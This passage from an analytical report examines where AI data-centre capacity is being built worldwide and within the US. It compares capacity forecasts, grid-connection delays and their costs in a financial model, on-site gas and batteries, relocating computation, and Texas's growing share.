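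Britain, Germany and Japan were once prominent in supercomputing but have only marginal shares of AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes this to a change in who builds the machines. In 2019, governments and universities owned most of the capacity, and the largest systems were used for scientific research. Companies' share rose from less than 40% that year to about 80% in 2025. Most of the companies with the money and customers to build at that scale were American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019. Having a large cloud company therefore became much more important for a country than its science budget.

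### Capacity under construction and planned

Xie and colleagues also used published expansion plans to estimate AI capacity in 2030. They expect 48.5 GW worldwide, including 35.3 GW in the US, 2.5 GW in China and 1.4 GW in the United Kingdom. The ten largest national markets would have 93% of the total.

Most other figures for the pipeline include ordinary data centres. The research firm BloombergNEF has published a regional breakdown of construction, which *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) dates to the end of September 2025. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) gives a newer forecast for the US. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the energy research firm Rystad Energy's forecast for China.

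The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts electricity use rather than capacity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that the world's data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The regional figures come from the IEA's 2025 report, as described in Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*. The IEA says its new world total is close to that report's projection, so both sets of figures can reasonably be used together.

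| What the figure counts | Date of estimate | World | US | China | Other regions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres in 2030 | November 2026 | 48.5 GW | 35.3 GW (73%) | 2.5 GW (5%) | UK 1.4 GW (3%) | Xie and colleagues |
| All data centres under construction, IT power | End of September 2025 | 23.1 GW | 15.9 GW (69%) | – | Asia-Pacific 3.2 GW; Europe, Middle East and Africa 2.9 GW | Arnold |
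| All data centres in 2030 | July 2026 | – | 118 GW | – | – | BloombergNEF |
| All data centres in 2030 | 2026 | – | 151.7 GW | – | – | S&P Global |
| All data centres in 2030 | 2026 | – | – | 60 GW | – | Selvaraju and colleagues |
| Electricity use of all data centres in 2030 | World 2026, US 2025 | 950 TWh | 425 TWh (45%) | – | – | IEA; Breakthrough Energy |

The world total of 48.5 GW for AI in 2030 is almost certainly too low. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database already have 15.7 GW of IT power and about 46% of the world's AI compute. If they have a similar share of the power, the world already has about 34 GW and would need to add only about 40% in four years to reach the 2030 figure. AI compute has been growing much faster than that. The total is probably too low because Xie and colleagues rely on documented plans, and companies have not yet published plans for many of the projects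 that will open in 2029 or 2030. Their figures are better evidence of how countries compare than of how much the world will build.

Forecasts for the US also differ widely. S&P Global's figure for 2030 is 34 GW higher than BloombergNEF's, a gap about as large as the total data centre capacity that S&P Global counts in China today. BloombergNEF raised its forecast by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026, mainly because companies announced another 101 GW of projects in those months. It expects AI to account for more than half of US data centre capacity. If that share applies to 2030, AI capacity would exceed 59 GW that year, compared with the 35.3 GW forecast by Xie and colleagues.

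### Where the figures undercount China

Selvaraju and colleagues expect China's data centre capacity to grow from 32 GW at the end of 2025 to 40 GW at the end of 2026 and 60 GW in 2030. AI and high-performance computing, which includes scientific simulation, make up 39% of capacity in 2026 (about 16 GW) and would make up 48% in 2030 (about 29 GW). Xie and colleagues expect 2.5 GW of AI capacity in China in 2030, less than a tenth as much.

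Chip numbers can serve as a rough check on both estimates. If China has a tenth of the world's 40 million H100e, it has about 4 million. At 82,000 H100e per 100 MW of IT power for Nvidia's H100s, or 45,000 for the older A100s, Chinese AI data centres would need:

4,000,000 ÷ 82,000 × 100 MW ≈ 4.9 GW (if all were H100s)

4,000,000 ÷ 45,000 × 100 MW ≈ 8.9 GW (if all were A100s)

Even the lower result is about twice what Xie and colleagues expect for 2030, so their inventory must be missing most of China's AI capacity. The higher result is only a little over half of Rystad's 16 GW for 2026. The gap would be smaller if the chips were slower than the A100, or if the result included scientific computers, as Rystad's figure does. Some of the capacity may also be unused. In 2024, the Chinese government set a target for data centres nationwide to use at least 60% of their capacity, which suggests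 that many were using less.

The inventory may be missing projects in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, for example. Companies including Huawei and ByteDance have secured around 10 GW of projects there, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. That is four times the AI capacity that Xie and colleagues expect in all of China, although the companies may not build all of it and some of it may not be for AI.

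BloombergNEF's construction figures seem to have the same gap. Arnold reports 3.2 GW under construction in all of Asia and the Pacific in September 2025, yet Rystad expects China alone to open 8 GW during 2026. Both figures can be right only if Chinese developers start and finish most of those projects within 15 months.

Smuggled chips could raise China's share above the 10% in the import figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled, about 3% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If the import figures missed all of these, China's share would be about 13%. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100e if the chips use as much power per unit of computing capacity as the H100. SemiAnalysis published its figure nearly a year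 after the date of Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its total for chips owned by Chinese companies. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the American hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis's higher figure for smuggling is consistent with that, at about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2026.

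### Is new building spreading capacity out or concentrating it?

Most of the evidence suggests that AI computing capacity will become modestly more concentrated in the United States. In the inventory by Xie and colleagues, the US had 67% of AI capacity in 2024. It would build 26.1 of the 34.7 GW that the world adds by 2030, or 75%, which would raise its share of the total to 73%.

Figures for all data centres also suggest that the US share of capacity is growing. JLL's figures imply that the US has about 45% of existing capacity, while Arnold's show it with 69% of the capacity under construction. The omission of Chinese projects exaggerates this difference, but adding 10 GW of them to Arnold's total would still leave the US with 48%, more than its existing share. JLL expects capacity to grow by 17% a year in the Americas, 12% in Asia and the Pacific, and 10% in Europe, the Middle East and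 Africa. At those rates, the Americas' share of the world's capacity would rise from half to about 56% in 2030.

The projected increase in the US share of AI capacity depends on four campuses, which account for 10.1 GW of the 2030 total: Project Matador and Stargate Abilene in Texas, Hyperion in Louisiana, and Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania. Without them, the US share would be 66%, slightly lower than in 2024, if every other project in the world went ahead. This is a harsh test, because Abilene is already partly running and some foreign projects will surely fail too. Still, delays at a few sites could keep the US share from rising.

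Capacity is spreading among the remaining countries. Xie and colleagues expect the electricity used by AI data centres to rise 28-fold in the United Kingdom, 9.7-fold in India and 8.1-fold in Malaysia between 2024 and 2030, compared with about 4.4-fold worldwide. These countries start from very low levels, with the UK rising from about 0.3 TWh to 8.1 TWh. Use would grow much more slowly in some established locations, by 67% in the Netherlands and 58% in Singapore. More countries would therefore have noticeable AI capacity in 2030, but the combined share of all countries outside the US would fall from 33% to 27% of the total.

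Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that the gigawatt-scale sites planned in France and Australia will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand face tighter American restrictions on advanced AI chips, which could slow Malaysia's growth in particular.

Counting projects instead of megawatts makes construction look far more evenly spread across regions. In September 2025 there were 311 sites under construction in the Americas, 283 in Asia and the Pacific, and 258 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sites in the Americas averaged 55 MW of IT power, compared with about 11 MW elsewhere. News coverage can give the same impression, because a 10 MW project is a large investment for a small town anywhere.

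The IEA's projection suggests that data centres in general are becoming more concentrated in the US and China, with little change in the US share. American data centres would use 130% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024. If that growth is steady, the US had about 44% of the world total in 2025 and will have 45% in 2030. China had about a quarter in 2025, based on Selvaraju and colleagues' estimate that data centres used 1.2% of the country's electricity. Together, the two countries had roughly 70% of consumption in 2025 but account for 80% of the projected growth to 2030, so the share held by other countries would shrink.

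The best evidence that AI capacity could become less concentrated in the US comes from a BloombergNEF scenario based on forecasts of chip sales. If only chip supply limited construction, the world would add up to 325 GW between 2023 and 2033. The US would get 207 GW, or 64%, compared with its 72% share of the AI compute acquired since 2022. BloombergNEF also expects energy constraints to keep US construction 63 GW below that 207 GW. Companies could respond by buying fewer chips, replacing old ones sooner, or installing more of them abroad. If they moved the whole 63 GW abroad, the US would get only 44% of the new capacity. A sustained electricity shortage in the US is probably the most plausible way for its share to fall substantially.

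The choice of source affects the size of the US share more than its direction of change. Replacing Xie and colleagues' 2030 figure for China with Rystad's 29 GW lowers the US share from 73% to 47%. Also replacing their US figure with the 59 GW implied by BloombergNEF's forecast raises it to about 60%. Even Rystad's higher figures for China do not show the country catching up quickly. Its AI capacity would grow by about 85% between the end of 2026 and 2030, whereas S&P Global expects total US data centre capacity to grow by more than 140% from March 2026 to 2030.

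Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All five are American but also build abroad, so a new site in Malaysia or the UK can add to both the host country's capacity and an American company's share of the world total.

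## Why does electricity supply decide where data centres go?

A company can build a large data centre in one to two years, but a new high-voltage line to supply it takes four to eight years to permit and build (Qu, Shi and colleagues, *Moving bits instead of watts*, 2026). Developers therefore look first for places where they can get electricity soon. The industry calls the wait between choosing a site and having the electricity to run it "time to power". This is separate from the price of electricity, which is only a small part of an AI data centre's cost.

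### How a site gets connected to the grid

The developer first sends a request to the local utility or grid operator, stating how much power the site will need and from what date. Large sites increasingly face separate rules. In June 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC (2026), suggested treating a new commercial or industrial customer as a "large load" if its peak demand at a single site is 50 MW or more.

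The request then joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator's permission to connect. When its turn comes, engineers simulate the grid with the new site on it. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, even if another line or a power station failed, and whether there is enough generation to meet the extra demand. They then list the upgrades needed and estimate their cost.

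Developers make queues longer than necessary by filing duplicate requests or seeking power for projects they may never build. Grid operators still have to study these requests, and may plan for demand that never arrives. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy that two-thirds of data centre requests disappear when developers have to pay.

The next step, building the upgrades, is usually the slowest. A modest site may need only a new substation, but one of several hundred megawatts often needs new transmission lines. In India a typical line between states takes 30 to 36 months, and disputes over land routinely add years. More than half of South Korea's recent grid projects are late, and one line to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule. The US built an average of 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year between 2012 and 2016.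 Shortages of transformers and other equipment add to the delays.

If the region also lacks generating capacity, the site may have to wait for new power plants. In 2024, American plants of more than 20 MW took a median of 30 months to be approved and another 35 months to begin operating, more than five years in all.

Finally, the utility connects the site and switches on the power, often in stages as the halls fill with servers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assume that a 100 MW site takes about a year to go from first operation to full capacity.

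They also compiled the following waits for a grid connection from IEA figures and local reporting.

| Place | Reported wait for a new data centre |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia, US | Up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Kanto (the Tokyo region), Japan | More than 5 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| California, US | 3 years |
| Italy and Malaysia | Under 3 years |
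| Queensland, Australia | More than 2 years |
| United States as a whole | 1–3 years |

Some of these figures are averages and others are maximums, so small differences between them mean little. The waits are longest where data centres already cluster. New sites in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait 7 to 10 years on average, and up to 13 years in the most congested markets, according to a study by the research organisation Interface (cited in Euronews, May 2026). Dublin has a de facto moratorium on new data centres until 2028.

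American regulators are trying to shorten the process. On the same day in June, FERC ordered the regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for large loads, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). It opened six separate proceedings instead of setting one national standard, which the law firm White & Case warns could lead to inconsistent rules. The operators replied in November. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). That would speed up the study but not the construction of the lines.

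### What electricity costs, and what a delay costs

Take a site with 1 GW of IT power that pays $60 per megawatt-hour for electricity. If the company writes off its servers over five years and the rest over 15, Epoch AI's capital costs give these main costs per year:

| Cost | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 | $0.5 billion |
| Servers and networks | $26 billion ÷ 5 | $5.2 billion |
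| Buildings, land and utility works | $12 billion ÷ 15 | $0.8 billion |

The electricity figure assumes that the computers run at full power all year and leaves out cooling. Correcting for both gives $0.4–0.6 billion, using the earlier ranges for overheads and average use. Electricity is about 8% of these costs, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 8%. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) gives higher capital costs of $40–50 billion per gigawatt for cutting-edge sites, which would make electricity's share smaller.

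A year's delay can cost far more. If the servers have already arrived and sit unused, the company loses a fifth of their working life, worth $5.2 billion, or as much as ten years of electricity. But chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a company that sees the delay coming may have only idle buildings. Tying up $12 billion in those buildings at a 6% cost of capital costs about $0.7 billion a year.

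The company also has to wait for its income. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a 100 MW site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A 1 GW site would earn nearly $2 billion a month, enough to pay for almost four years of its electricity.

### The Carnegie Endowment's financial model

To compare these effects properly, Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and a colleague built a model of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. It estimates the site's "life cycle value", which is what all its future profits are worth today:

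Life cycle value = sum over 12 years of (revenue − running costs − taxes − investment) ÷ 1.06ᵗ + terminal value

Here *t* is the number of years from now, and dividing by 1.06ᵗ discounts later money at 6% a year after inflation, the researchers' estimate of what capital costs a large technology company. The terminal value, which covers everything after year 12, is eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, discounted in the same way.

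The site uses Nvidia's GB200 servers. It initially rents out each chip for $10 an hour, keeps its chips busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. The researchers ran the model once with the site waiting for a grid connection and once with gas generators powering it until the connection arrives, then averaged the results. In the US, the site has a life cycle value of about $10 billion. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

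| Change | Loss of life cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
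| Immediate tax write-off for equipment ends | $61 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

The cost of a one-year delay follows almost directly from the 6% discount rate. Moving $10 billion of value back by a year reduces it by:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $566 million

That is within 5% of the model's result. A developer that borrows at 10% would lose about 9% of the value instead of 5–6%, so delays hurt heavily indebted companies more than the hyperscalers in the model. The calculation also leaves out what an AI developer loses when a competitor trains a better model first. The figures for shorter delays are less reliable because the model discounts money in whole years, which is why a six-month delay costs more than half as much as a one-year delay.

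#### Results by country

The researchers estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the US, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In most of the other countries, it takes between two and three years.

The ranking by value largely follows these times. The UAE comes first, 3.5% above the US in second. Finland and Canada come next, then India in fifth, and Germany is last. A further year's delay would drop the US to fifth, while building nine months faster would put it first. India would rise to second if it could build a year faster. These estimates leave out the war in Iran. In a scenario of prolonged conflict, the UAE falls to sixth, 7.8% below the US.

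Since the leading countries are only a few percentage points apart, the ranking depends heavily on the time estimates, which are uncertain. For the US, the researchers started from 20 sites in Epoch AI's database. Sites with their own power had taken or were expected to take 13 months on average, and sites on the grid 25 months. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the database may favour fast projects. For India's grid, they relied mainly on two projects by one company, Colt, and settled on 39 months. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates outside the US. The estimates also start once a project has its main permits and a plan for its power, so they leave out some of the delay in places where getting these is slow.

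#### Does speed really matter more than price?

A one-year delay costs only about a quarter more than a doubling of the electricity price. Prices rarely differ that much between two sites in the same country, but they can differ by more between countries. Industrial electricity in the United Kingdom costs about three times as much as in the US. By the model's figures, paying British prices would cost an American site about $880 million more, the same as an 18-month delay. Price can therefore matter as much as speed when a company chooses between countries.

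Revenue matters more than either. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5%, so an increase of about 2% would match the UAE's advantage over the US. The model uses the same revenue for every country. Cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips were within 10% of one another in most countries, but 23% higher in South Korea. If that difference lasted, it would raise the value of a Korean site by almost 40% and easily make up for its 40-month wait. It may not last, since new construction could bring prices down.

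The results also assume that AI computing remains very profitable. In the model's base case, electricity costs less than 5% of revenue. If rental prices fell sharply, the same electricity bill would take a larger share of revenue, and cheap power would matter more.

### Ways to shorten the wait

#### Gas generators on site

The most common shortcut is behind-the-meter gas, where the developer runs the site on its own turbines or engines and usually plans to switch to the grid later. SpaceXAI's first Colossus site in Memphis uses about 460 MW of turbines. Buying and installing this equipment in the US typically takes one to two years.

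The Carnegie model gives a rough idea of whether it pays to run a data centre on gas generators until its grid connection arrives. In the scenario with generators, doubling the price of the turbines costs $168 million and doubling the price of gas costs $20 million, so the turbines and fuel must cost roughly those amounts. Together they come to about $190 million for 100 MW, not counting maintenance. Fuel is a small part of this because the generators run only temporarily. In the US, they bring the site into operation a year earlier, which is worth $543 million.

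A site that relies on gas for longer costs more. Without the grid as a backup, it needs spare generators for breakdowns, maintenance and sudden swings in demand. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the site uses, or 1.3–1.7 GW for a 1 GW site. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the approach works well for a few hundred megawatts but becomes difficult for gigawatt sites. Large turbines can also take two to three years or more to arrive, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster when many developers want it at once.

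On-site power is nevertheless growing quickly in the US. Xie and colleagues project that it will supply 20% of the electricity used by American AI data centres in 2030. The simplest type of gas turbine would generate 83% of this on-site electricity, hydrogen fuel cells 10%, and gas engines and more efficient gas plants most of the rest. These simple turbines emit more greenhouse gas per unit of electricity than almost any national grid that supplies AI data centres. In Tennessee, on-site gas raises AI data centres' emissions from the grid average of 330 grams per kilowatt-hour to 512.

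The IEA's forecast for on-site gas is higher. Xie and colleagues expect American AI sites to use 177 TWh in 2030, and 20% of that is 35 TWh, or 4 GW on average. Generators that run a site at 70% of its peak, with 50% spare capacity, would need a total capacity of:

4 GW ÷ 0.7 × 1.5 ≈ 9 GW

The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas at data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. Its figure covers all data centres, not just AI ones. Xie and colleagues count only the on-site plants they found in published plans, so 20% could be too low. But the IEA's satellite tracking shows developers have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of US projects with on-site gas, and some of the others will probably never go ahead.

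The capacity of American gas projects under development in the first half of 2026 was already 50% above the 2025 total, according to an analysis by the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor described in the Washington Examiner's *US pulls ahead of China in building natural gas*.

#### Batteries and solar power

Batteries store electricity but do not generate it, so they cannot replace a grid connection. They can smooth the rapid swings in power demand that AI work causes and carry a site through short periods when the grid is overloaded. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030.

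The cost of batteries depends mainly on how long they have to last. A 1 GW site needs 1 GWh of storage for every hour it runs without other power, so covering two hours of peak demand takes 2 GWh, while covering a 12-hour night takes 12 GWh. Solar farms with batteries also need a lot of land, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite research suggesting that they could compete with gas turbines on cost in sunny places such as the American Southwest, Australia and Spain. Google is building data centres in Minnesota alongside 1.9 GW of wind, solar and battery capacity, so such projects are feasible at a large scale.

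#### Flexible connections

Grids have to be large enough for the few hours of the year when demand is highest. A flexible or "non-firm" connection lets a site use the spare capacity the rest of the time. The site agrees to draw less power from the grid when capacity is short, and in return the operator can connect it before all the grid upgrades are finished. If data centres cut their grid demand 1% of the time, the US and the European Union could take on about 110 GW of new data centres, according to IEA figures that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite.

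A site that stopped completely for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, would lose about 1% of its revenue. By the Carnegie model's figures, that would reduce the site's value by 1.7%. For a 100 MW site, the loss would be about $170 million, less than a third of the cost of a one-year delay. It could be smaller, because the operator can use batteries, postpone training or send work to another region. However, cloud companies cannot shut down critical services for hours, so flexible connections suit some sites better than others.

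US rules on who must cut electricity use, and when, are still unsettled. FERC has approved a non-firm service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid that serves the central states, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. But in October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that lack matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

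PJM is also trying to get power plants built faster. According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*, a temporary fast track can advance up to ten generation projects of at least 250 MW each per year in 2026 and 2027. The article advises companies planning a campus of 500 MW or more to arrange their generation and grid connection in parallel. A developer with a power plant ready to build may therefore have an advantage over one with only land.

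### How much do the other factors matter?

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse company reports, policy documents and news coverage from 2015 to 2025. In these sources, the main factors attracting companies to a location were renewable energy, good fibre networks, a cool climate and stable policy.

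The mix of factors varies by region and company. State support and local demand matter more in Asia and the Pacific, while government incentives matter more in the Middle East. Microsoft and Oracle appear to choose sites for favourable regulation and taxes, Google and Meta for renewable energy and good connections, and Amazon for closeness to its customers. This method shows what companies and journalists write about, which may differ from why a company chose a site. A company has good reason to mention renewable energy in its annual report even if it chose the site because a substation had spare capacity.

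Chen and colleagues also estimated the strain on regional power systems in 2030 by dividing data centres' electricity demand by each region's total generation. The ratio approaches 0.5 in Ireland, exceeds 0.25 in Oregon, is between 0.2 and 0.3 in Virginia, and is below 0.1 in Texas, Japan and Australia. Data centres can therefore use up the spare power that helped to attract them to a region. The ratio leaves out local grid bottlenecks, so a low figure does not guarantee a quick connection. Japan's ratio is low, but sites in the Tokyo region wait more than five years for one.

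Qu and colleagues estimated construction costs, excluding servers, in more than 4,000 regions and calculated how much some of these factors raise those costs. The last column compares their figures with Epoch AI's total of $38 per watt, which includes servers.

| Factor | Largest increase in cost per watt | Share of $38 |
|---|---|---|
| **Site on the grid** | | |
| Energy (grid limits, reliability and price) | $1.38, in Europe and North America | 3.6% |
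| Land or water | Under $0.52, even in North Africa and Latin America | 1.4% |
| New fibre connections | $0.18, in West Asia and sub-Saharan Africa | 0.5% |
| **Site with its own generation** | | |
| Land | $2.11, in the US | 5.6% |
| Water | $1.50, in West Asia | 3.9% |

Land and water matter more when a site generates its own power, because solar panels, wind turbines and power stations need space, and many power stations need cooling water. Land for the data centre alone is cheap. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that 250 acres for a 100 MW site would cost about $61 million at average US prices for data centre land, or roughly 1% of the capital cost. Land that already has access to power sells for much more, but most of the extra price is for the power.

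Tax is probably the strongest of the remaining factors. State incentives in the US are worth more than half the cost of a year's delay. The Carnegie ranking leaves out India's planned 20-year tax holiday for foreign operators, which could lift India above the US. Climate matters much less, since a hot location adds only about a ninth of the cost of a year's delay.

Data laws affect income more than cost. If a country requires companies to keep certain data within its borders, a local data centre can serve customers that a foreign one cannot. Since 2% more revenue can outweigh the UAE's whole advantage over the US, even a small group of such customers could justify a site with expensive power and a long wait.

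### When is it cheaper to move computation than electricity?

A company that cannot get power near its users can build elsewhere and send the results through fibre-optic cables. Whether this is practical depends first on how long users can wait. Qu and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds for a request and its answer, of which 5 milliseconds are for processing. A round trip takes 0.010 milliseconds per kilometre of fibre, and cables run about 1.2 times as far as a straight line. The greatest possible distance is therefore:

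(100 − 5) ÷ (0.010 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km

London and New York are about 5,600 km apart, so a site in either city could serve users in the other. With a delay limit of 50 milliseconds, the maximum distance falls to 3,750 km. Qu and colleagues assume that 25% of AI work, such as training, can run anywhere in the world at any time of day. They assume that 5% of computing, such as robot control, has to stay close to its users, and that the rest can move within the distance limit.

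The work must also involve little data for the electricity it uses. Sending a gigabyte takes about 0.06 kilowatt-hours (kWh). If a chatbot's answer takes 0.3 watt-hours to compute and contains 10 kilobytes of text, one kWh produces about 3,300 answers, or 0.033 gigabytes. Sending them takes 0.002 kWh, or 0.2% of the electricity used to compute them. A power line that loses 5% of its electricity would waste 25 times as much. Sending data loses its advantage over sending electricity at about 0.8 gigabytes per kWh, which streaming video could exceed but text would not.

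Moving the computation saves the most money when a site near its users would otherwise need its own power plant. In the scenario with slow growth in AI, Qu and colleagues found that relocation lowers average construction costs from $17.70 per watt with local power generation to $9.60. Those figures exclude servers, which cost the same in both places. Adding Epoch AI's $26 per watt for servers and networks gives totals of $43.70 and $35.60, a saving of about 19%. Relocation saves much less where the local grid has spare capacity.

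Relocation could also save time. Qu and colleagues project that 10–15% of the world's data centre capacity will still be waiting for a connection in 2030 even if countries expand their power systems locally, and that relocation could bring more than 95% of it into operation. If AI grows slowly, Canada would receive 47% of the relocated capacity and Norway 18%. If AI grows fast, the best locations would start to fill up and Canada's share would be 29%. About 45% of the relocated capacity would come from the US.

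These results describe what a single planner could achieve by minimising costs worldwide. The model includes the cost of building fibre connections but doesn't limit how much data the cables can carry, because companies currently use only about half of the installed undersea capacity. Its constraints cover energy, water, fibre, land and financial risk, but not data laws or export controls. Tightening the time limit from 100 to 50 milliseconds raises the share of delayed capacity by only about 3%, so distance to users is probably a weaker obstacle than politics.

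Companies are not yet relocating on anything like this scale. Most of the AI capacity in published plans is still in the US, and many American developers facing a long wait to connect to the grid are installing gas turbines instead of building in Canada.

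## Where inside the United States is capacity going?

The American data centre industry grew up around Northern Virginia, in the suburbs of Washington, D.C. The area is still growing, but most new AI capacity is going elsewhere, above all to Texas. In the inventory by Xie and colleagues, Texas and Virginia had almost the same AI capacity in 2024. If published plans are carried out, Texas will have four times as much as Virginia by 2030.

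| State | AI capacity, 2024 | AI capacity, 2030 | Share of US total, 2024 | Share of US total, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.9 GW | 12.1 GW | 21% | 34% |
| Louisiana | Near zero | 3.8 GW | Near zero | 11% |
| Pennsylvania | – | 3.6 GW | – | 10% |
| Virginia | 1.8 GW | 3.0 GW | 20% | 8% |
| Tennessee | 1.1 GW | – | 12% | – |
| United States | 9.2 GW | 35.3 GW | 100% | 100% |

Texas alone would add 10.2 GW, or 39% of the AI capacity that the US adds over those six years. The forecasts for Louisiana and Pennsylvania are less certain because each state has one of the country's four largest planned campuses (Hyperion and Wildcat Ridge, respectively), and cancelling that campus could remove much of the state's forecast growth.

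The largest operating sites are already outside Virginia. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, Stargate Abilene is in Texas, New Carlisle is in Indiana and Fairwater Atlanta is in Georgia. Epoch AI covers 14 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

### What the newest construction surveys show

Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest data centre construction market in North America in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Developers there were building nearly 2,900 MW, compared with 1,803 MW already in place. Growth figures that CBRE (2026) reported in March suggest that Atlanta had only about 1,000 MW at the end of 2024. Northern Virginia still had by far the most capacity, at 4,497 MW, but only 11 MW of it was vacant.

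Atlanta leads CBRE's ranking, but the ranking covers only eight established markets, which had 7.5 GW under construction. None of them is in West Texas, Louisiana, Pennsylvania or Ohio. JLL counts 66 GW under construction across North America, almost nine times as much, including 28 GW that companies are building for their own use. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that Texas has 26 GW built or under construction and Virginia has 13 GW.

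JLL also found that 77% of the capacity under construction was in "frontier markets", places outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia and Silicon Valley. At the end of 2025 that share was 64% of a little over 35 GW, according to CommercialSearch's *Data Center Expansions Push the Sector Into New Territory*. If the two counts are comparable, frontier markets received about nine-tenths of the increase. However, the total nearly doubled in six months, so JLL may also have widened its count.

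### Why some states attract more than others

#### Grid rules

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) under state supervision and largely outside FERC's authority. State politicians can therefore loosen or tighten the connection rules quickly. Virginia, Pennsylvania and most of Ohio share a grid operator, PJM, so local congestion is a better explanation than PJM's rules for why Pennsylvania is gaining on Virginia. A new site in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a connection.

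#### Gas and land

Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania are among the country's largest gas producers, which makes it easier to fuel on-site generators there. Sean Farney, JLL's vice president for data centre strategy, describes West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas as "energy-rich, build-friendly markets", as Steele reports. CBRE attributes growing interest in Nevada, Pennsylvania and Michigan to abundant land, more flexible permits and potentially easier access to power, according to WCBM's *Data center market coming off record year amid demand from AI, more*.

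#### Taxes

Texas has one of the most generous tax incentives for data centres, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026). In the Carnegie model, losing state tax incentives costs a site about as much as a six-month delay. A tax break can therefore settle the choice between two states with similar waits for power, but it cannot make up for a wait several years longer.

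#### Permits

Permit speed can affect where parts of a single project are built. The owner of Colossus 2 installed the site's first gas turbines across the Tennessee border in Mississippi. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers thought the owner may have done this to get faster approval.

### Texas

Texas spent about a decade building one of the country's most favourable sets of rules for data centres, according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Tightens Oversight of Data Center Development*. By August 2026, companies had asked ERCOT to connect 474 GW of new demand, more than five times the grid's record peak (Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*). Data centres made up 427 GW of this, or about 90%. BloombergNEF expects all US data centres to reach only 118 GW in 2030, so most of these projects will probably never be built.

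The long queue makes on-site power attractive. Xie and colleagues found plans for 5.3 GW of AI capacity in Texas with its own generation by 2030, up from practically none in 2024. That is 52% of the AI capacity the state would add. The generators would have to be larger than the sites they supply. With the 30–70% of spare capacity that the IEA considers necessary, they would total:

5.3 GW × 1.3 ≈ 6.9 GW

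5.3 GW × 1.7 ≈ 9.0 GW

Texas would also have most of the on-site generation at American AI data centres. Its AI data centres would use 50.8 TWh in 2030. If those with their own generation run as heavily as the rest, they would use about 22 TWh, more than 60% of the on-site electricity that Xie and colleagues project for American AI sites. This generation relies mainly on gas, and its emissions would cancel out nearly all the emissions that Texas saves by cleaning up its grid.

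#### The 2026 pause

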